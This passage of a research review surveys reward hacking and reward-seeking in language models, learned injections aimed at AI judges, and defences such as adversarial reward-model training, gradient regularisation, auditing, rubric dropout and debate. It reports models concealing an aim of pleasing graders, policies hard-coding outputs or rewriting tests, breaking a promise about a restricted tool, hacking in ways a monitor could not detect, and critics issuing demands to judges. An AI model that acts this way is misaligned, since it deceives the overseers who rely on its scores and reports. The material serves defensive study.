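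The model exploited the remaining five as well. It also acted on new biases described only in its prompt. In this test, the prompt contained several news articles, including, for example, one that said reward models overrate blocks of code. When asked about a different article, the model sometimes added an unnecessary code block to its answer. It acted on biases attributed to reward models more often than on those attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible.

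The researchers trained the model to know about the biases, use 47 of them and conceal its aim. They measured whether this extended to biases that training hadn't rewarded. The experiment shows that a model can learn to please graders in general, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches this. The behaviour was much weaker when the team left out the documents about biases.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in Llama 3.3 70B, training it on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using reinforcement learning. This model also exploited the five held-out biases. It initially admitted its aim when questioned, but almost never did after further training to conceal it.

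### Measuring reward-seeking in a model trained for capability

OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research have looked for a similar tendency in models that weren't trained to have it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

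To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one feature, such as a particular way of writing a loop in code, and another authority prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The other authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The measure is

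$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed the other authority would have a gap of −100. Because the two authorities always disagree, a positive gap can't come merely from the documents making one feature more familiar.

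The team applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap generally grew during reinforcement learning, while the gaps stayed fairly small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't complete its task without it. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

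Here, the researchers deliberately trained in the beliefs but not the growing tendency to act on them. They used separate models to check the measure. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Other models, trained to please one chosen authority, showed the largest gap in favour of that authority on short programming tasks.

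Compared with the Anthropic experiment, this is better evidence that reward-seeking can arise from ordinary reinforcement learning. But the main results come from one training run without safety training, so they don't show how reward-seeking the released o3 was. And the tests measured coding style and honesty, not whether a model writes messages to its grader.

One example comes close to prompt injection. A late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The data overrode the user's request but contained no instruction. The model acted on it only because of what it implied about the reward. The article about code blocks had a similar effect on Anthropic's model. A description of what the grader rewards can have the same effect as an instruction if the model seeks reward.

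### Is learned text to a grader an injection?

Suppose a policy learns during training to end its answers with a command to the judge, and the judge follows it. Researchers could call this prompt injection because of how it works, or reward hacking because of how it arose. The cases above differ on both points.

| Text | Does it pass for an instruction or a message from someone with authority? | Where does it come from? |
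|---|---|---|
| Hidden request for a good review | Yes | The paper's author wants the paper accepted |
| ICML's hidden phrases | Yes | The organisers want to detect AI use |
| Command to a judge, learned in training | Yes | Training rewarded it |
| Padding learned in training | No | Training rewarded it |
| Gibberish found by a search | No | A researcher is testing a reward model |

The argument for calling the learned command an injection is that the judge follows text it should have treated as data, just as an assistant does when it obeys instructions in a web page. The wording doesn't show the judge whether a person or a training process produced it. Subramanian therefore recommends measuring a decision model's resistance to injections before it judges text from either "an optimizer or a user".

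Text aimed at a grader doesn't have to be a blunt command to work like a prompt injection. One of Liu and colleagues' policies wrote extra requirements that GPT-4.1, the grader, mistook for the user's. GPT-4.1 would have been right to apply them if the user had set them, so its mistake was about who wrote them, as in a prompt injection.

The argument against calling such text a prompt injection depends on who wrote it and why. Willison, NIST, and Wallace and colleagues all define prompt injection as an attack, and an ordinary policy isn't attacking anyone. Calling a command the policy learned to write an injection could lead the developer to look for an intruder. It also suggests that removing the text would solve the problem, but the policy would keep producing it.

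Intent is an awkward test, though. ICML meant no harm to the authors or the review process when it used hidden phrases, but The Transmitter still calls the similar NeurIPS instructions indirect prompt injections. The test is even harder to apply to reward-seeking models, because if a model represents its grader and chooses its words to influence it, it is less convincing to say that nobody intended this. No study described here has shown a reward-seeking model writing commands to its grader for that reason, so this remains a possibility rather than an explanation of the known cases.

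On balance, whether text counts as an injection should depend on its form, and the name should also indicate where the text came from. "Learned injection" would fit a command or false message that a policy learned in training and a judge mistakes for someone else's words. The training process that produced it is still reward hacking. Padding, empty answers and gibberish that raises a scalar score are exploits but not injections, because they don't depend on a mistake about who is speaking.

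## Which defences work, and does one defence serve against both?

Several defences make graders harder to exploit, but none has eliminated exploits. Defences against prompt injection can stop a judge from obeying commands in an answer, but not from overrating answers that are padded, flattering or empty. Developers therefore need separate defences against the two problems, although they can search for both in much the same way.

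A defence against exploits can change the grader, the algorithm that trains the policy, or the rule that turns the grader's output into a reward.

### Training graders on their own mistakes

The most direct remedy for an exploit is to add it to the reward model's training data as an example of a bad answer. This requires finding exploits first, a search that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues automated in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. A large disagreement suggests that the target has made a mistake.

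The attacker succeeded against three leading reward models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters. In 79% to 100% of the pairs that human annotators checked, the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher, while the annotators preferred the other one. One reward model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest overrated answers without punctuation.

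The team tested the defence itself only on reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the preference data, pairing each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a standard one. Their best scores were only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could run longer without going wrong. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

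Adv-RM can't find a mistake that both reward models make. Adding more than about 1,000 examples also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. Skipping the attacker and penalising any answer on which reward models disagree would be simpler, but it would add noise to the reward for ordinary answers. Among those answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, so disagreement is still useful for finding exploits.

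Training against one kind of exploit may not protect a reward model from others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used several methods to harden 3-billion-parameter reward models. In one test, they made up to hundreds of edits to a bad answer to try to get the reward model to score it above a good one. In another, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and checked whether its score rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

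| Reward model's extra training | Simple typos and word changes | Token swaps guided by the model's internals | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The paper calls the last attack "content injection", but it isn't prompt injection because the sentences contain no instructions. Plausible word swaps nearly always succeeded eventually, although the combined defence raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. Wu and colleagues had proposed training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, but this offered little protection.

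The combined defence also improved training. With a language model as judge, 8-billion-parameter policies trained against a hardened reward model won about 46% of comparisons with policies trained against a standard one and lost 39% to 43%. They also stayed closer to the starting policy. These benefits did not show up in ordinary benchmarks, where the hardened 3-billion-parameter reward model was slightly less accurate than the standard one (62.9% compared with 63.3%).

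Hardening a judge has similar limits. Gupta and Joshi's review describes a study by Li and others (not the team that tested AI reviewers) in which hardening cut a judge's mean number of false positives by 94%, from 655 to 42, but a fresh search for exploits still succeeded between 8.75% and 31% of the time. These figures describe the judge, not a policy trained against it. Where reference answers exist, a discriminative verifier may be better than a hardened judge, since such verifiers resisted nearly all the worthless answers that Huang and colleagues tried.

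Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, applied the same idea to graders that score each step of a solution. One model turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones, and the process reward model learns to detect them. As detection improves, the errors get harder to spot. When the trained process reward model guided other models, their accuracy on mathematics was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. But the guided models sampled each step at most five times, which is far less optimisation than a training run. Experiments by Tiwari and colleagues give reason for caution, because one of their process reward models withstood a search for exploits and then gave its maximum score to a policy that solved nothing.

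### Changing how the policy learns

The KL penalty is the usual way to restrain a policy, but it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics with and without the penalty. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5% when the grader was an easily fooled judge, but lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% when the grader was a reliable rule-based program.

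The team proposes gradient regularisation as a replacement. Their starting point is that many exploits are fragile. A judge might accept a wrong answer because of one peculiar piece of formatting, in which case a small change to the policy would lose the reward. A policy that has learned to solve the problem should keep most of its reward after such a change. So instead of penalising distance from the starting policy, they penalise steepness:

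$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's parameters, $J$ is the average reward from the grader, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_{\phi} J$ measures how quickly the reward changes as the parameters change. It is zero at the top of any peak but large on the slopes of a sharp one, so the penalty steers training towards broad, flat peaks.

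| Training | Mathematics, 0.5B policy, judge as grader | Mathematics, 1.5B policy, judge as grader | Chat, 3B policy, reward model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 26.3% |
| No protection | 20.7% | 1.9% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 59.2% |

The mathematics columns give accuracy, and the chat column gives the share of comparisons won against reference answers. In one set-up, gradient regularisation increased total time by only about 1%. It lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

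Another method in the paper keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the frozen reference model with the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty didn't achieve the same result, so the policy's greater freedom to change doesn't fully explain the benefit. Between resets, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers.

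The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin a solution. Some exploits also aren't fragile. If a reward model consistently scores longer answers higher, a policy that pads its answers may earn nearly the same reward after small changes. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour a flat but wrong reward peak, though they didn't see this happen.

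*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) introduces GRAFT, which lets the policy learn to hack but confines that learning to certain parameters, which the developer then removes. GRAFT relies on a separate monitor to flag suspected reward hacking, but the monitor can be weak.

In a test on a coding task with Qwen3-8B, penalising every answer that a monitor flagged taught the policy to hack in ways the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT improved the policy's performance on the task without making it more likely to hack. In toy environments with a much smaller model, detecting only some kinds of hack was enough to suppress the others too, though the training there also included a limited penalty based on the monitor. A variant of GRAFT used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on coding examples. The model never hacked, even when prompts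 encouraged it to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered examples. This result doesn't show how GRAFT would perform in reinforcement learning at that size.

### Checking answers before rewarding them

A reward model's internal state may contain signs of an exploit that its final score omits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a small network, the auditor, to read that internal state and estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. Its opponent is a policy that tries to get high scores without being caught. Once the auditor is good enough, the team freezes it and uses it to reduce the rewards for suspicious answers in ordinary RLHF:

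$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply the reward is reduced. Among high-scoring answers, the auditor gave genuine ones an average $A$ of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, a genuine answer with the average $A$ keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit with the average $A$ keeps 4%. The formula works only with positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

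Beigi and colleagues also compared their method with several others, which few papers do. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of their three tasks. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming a coding problem includes hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Coding problems gamed | Coding problems solved |
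|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No added defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the opponent's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

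The KL penalty reduced sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by nine points. Adv-RM kept more of the benefit of training, but probably missed many exploits because its two reward models had the same biases. Retraining the reward model on the auditor's opponent prevented exploits more effectively, and auditing was more effective still.

The comparison probably makes auditing look somewhat better than it is, because its inventors ran every method and knew their own best. Auditing also needs access to the reward model's internals, and it can't correct biases in the human preferences. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit worked fairly well on some others. Training on either sycophancy or padding helped detect both, but helped much less with gamed code.

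### Making the reward less predictable

A rubric that stays the same throughout training is easy to exploit, because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already marks every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging.

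In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on science questions with a cheap judge and tested with a stronger one from another company. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen by about 21 points by step 600. With dropout removing half the criteria, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by about 16 points. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On medical questions, dropout's gain late in training was only 2 points, and removing 60% of the criteria gave worse results than removing none.

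Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. Suppose three criteria all reward clear structure, and each has a 50% chance of removal. If each is removed independently, the chance of removing all three is only 12.5% ($0.5^3$), so a tidy template usually still gets some reward. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%. In the experiments, block removal improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

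### Asking the judge for evidence

Judges sometimes give credit to an answer that claims to meet a criterion but lacks the required content. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy that exploited this constantly. When asked for a physics derivation, it described the derivation instead of carrying it out, asserted that every section was clearly labelled, and got full marks.

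The team ran a keyword search for such claims on 4,096 of this policy's answers and regraded the 3,082 that it flagged, leaving the other scores unchanged. They told the judge not to credit such claims and required it to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Grading | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
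|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.830 |
| New instructions and required quotations | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Most of the improvement came from the new instructions, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of having to find a quotation. The team used this procedure to evaluate answers, not to reward them, so no policy had the chance to adapt to it. A policy in training might learn to write text that is easy to quote but wrong, since a quotation shows only that a sentence is present. This weakness may matter for the false refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help. A judge that had to quote evidence could have quoted the invented usage policy.

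The policy's earlier training also mattered. The policy that made empty claims had first imitated complete answers from a larger model that was trying to maximise the rubric score. A second policy wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on them. After both policies went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, the keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The second policy's score barely changed on regrading (0.894 to 0.889). This fits Lyu and colleagues' idea of exposure, and measuring exposure before training might have caught the problem.

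### Debate

In debate training, a second model helps the judge by looking for mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The same policy, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution and then, with a different prompt, criticised it. A smaller model judged whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times. The solution's reward was the share of votes that accepted it, and the critique's reward was the remaining share. If six votes accepted the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

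Without the critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed $(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6)$, or about 45%, of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points because, on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

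Debate introduced its own exploit. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and longer, the critic won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but may also have cut useful explanations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a companion post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that even with the limit, the critic wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Such demands are close to the learned injections described earlier. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar study by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

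Debate is also slower than ordinary training. Half of each batch trains the critic, and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. After training, the developer discards the critic, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

### How thoroughly researchers have tested these defences

Tests run during reinforcement learning are the most informative, because the policy can adapt to the defence. Few of these tests involved large policies.

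| Defence | Largest policy trained with it by reinforcement learning | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 8 billion parameters | Three times the computing of ordinary RLHF |
| Combined hardening | 8 billion | Extra reward model training |
| Gradient regularisation | 3 billion | About 1% more time per step in one set-up |
| GRAFT | 8 billion | A monitor |
| Auditing | 8 billion | Training an auditor and its opponent |
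| Rubric dropout | 8 billion | No extra judge calls |
| Debate | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Writing critiques, and slower learning |
| Quoted evidence | None | Longer judge outputs |
| Hardened process reward models | None | Training a model that creates errors |

The small scale is a serious limitation, since stronger policies may find exploits that weaker ones miss. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. The company says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. This removes the source of some exploits, but only if someone notices the flaw.

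### Defences against prompt injection

Defences against prompt injection are meant to make an assistant follow instructions only from people with the authority to give them, or to limit the damage when it follows others.

One approach is to train the model on conflicting instructions from different sources. If a web page tells an assistant to ignore its user, training rewards the assistant for continuing with the user's request. OpenAI's GPT-Red supplies difficult examples for this training and is the closest counterpart to Adv-RM. Both use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, then use the attacker's successes to train the target.

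GPT-Red can often verify that an attack worked by checking whether the target carried out a particular action, such as changing a price. Adv-RM has to establish that an answer is bad, and during the search it can only check this against a second reward model, which may also be wrong. This probably makes it easier to collect reliable training examples for prompt injection than for reward-model exploits, although Wallace and colleagues still needed checks to exclude unrealistic attacks.

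Hardening a system against either attacker doesn't guarantee protection against methods that attacker didn't discover. GPT-5.6 had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks and resisted every replayed human attack, yet GPT-Red still found new attacks that worked. Similarly, a fresh search against the hardened judge in Gupta and Joshi's review found exploits that hardening had missed. In both cases, testing only with old attacks would overstate how well the defence works.

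A second approach is to mark untrusted text as data. The application places a web page or file between labels and tells the model to treat the text between them as information, never as instructions. This is easy to add and needs no retraining. But a model can still mistake who wrote a passage despite the label, so results vary greatly between models. Subramanian's judges all had a similar instruction, yet the false note had almost no effect on some and often misled others.

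The third approach is to limit what the assistant can do, which works even when the model is completely fooled. GPT-Red's attack got the vending-machine agent to lower a price to $0.50, the minimum the agent could set. A minimum closer to the cost of each item would have prevented most of the loss. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them may write a message for an attacker, but the user has a chance to stop it.

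This invented example shows how the approaches work together. Suppose attackers plant instructions in 1,000 emails and the assistant obeys 4% of them. If it can send messages by itself, about 40 attacks succeed. If it needs the user's approval and users catch nine in ten suspicious drafts, about four succeed. Requiring approval is less convenient, because users must also approve all the harmless messages, and they may stop reading them carefully.

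### What carries over

Marking an answer as data helps a judge that would otherwise obey commands in it. It doesn't help against padding or flattery, because the judge already treats these as part of the answer and overrates them. It also doesn't help against empty answers, which contain no commands to ignore. Telling a scalar reward model what counts as an instruction would be pointless, because it can't follow instructions.

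A judge may therefore need two separate rules. One version of the grading prompt in *OPD Before RL* includes both. To deal with injections, the judge must treat the whole conversation as untrusted quoted material and never obey instructions in it. To deal with exploits that contain no instruction, it must refuse credit for unsupported claims of quality, lists of things an answer should contain, and repeated keywords. The team didn't measure the effect of each rule separately.

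The table shows what each defence should do, given how it works. Researchers have tested only some of these combinations.

| Defence | Padding or an empty answer | A command to a judge | An injection against an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a grader on exploits | Helps with similar exploits | Helps if the examples include commands | No direct effect |
| Changing how the policy learns | Can make the exploit less likely | Can make the command less likely | No direct effect |
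| Rubric dropout | Slows some exploits | Little effect if the command wins every criterion | No direct effect |
| Ranking sources or marking text as data | No direct effect | Helps | Helps |
| Limiting permissions | Doesn't correct the score | Doesn't correct the score | Limits the damage |

Defences that change the training reward can't protect a deployed assistant from prompt injection in a web page, because the page's author isn't learning from that reward. Debate doesn't help either, since the critic no longer runs once the assistant is deployed.

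Permissions matter in training when the policy can act on its environment. A coding agent might pass its tests by rewriting them. Making the tests read-only would prevent this, much as a price floor restrains the vending-machine agent. But read-only tests wouldn't stop the coding agent from hard-coding the expected outputs, because that requires no forbidden action. The grader would still have to detect that the program doesn't solve the problem.

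Some systems need both kinds of defence. An AI that reviews research papers may encounter a hidden command in one and impressive but empty prose in another. Marking the papers as data could protect it from the command, and requiring quoted evidence could help with the prose. Leaving the final decision to a person who reads the paper would limit the harm from either.
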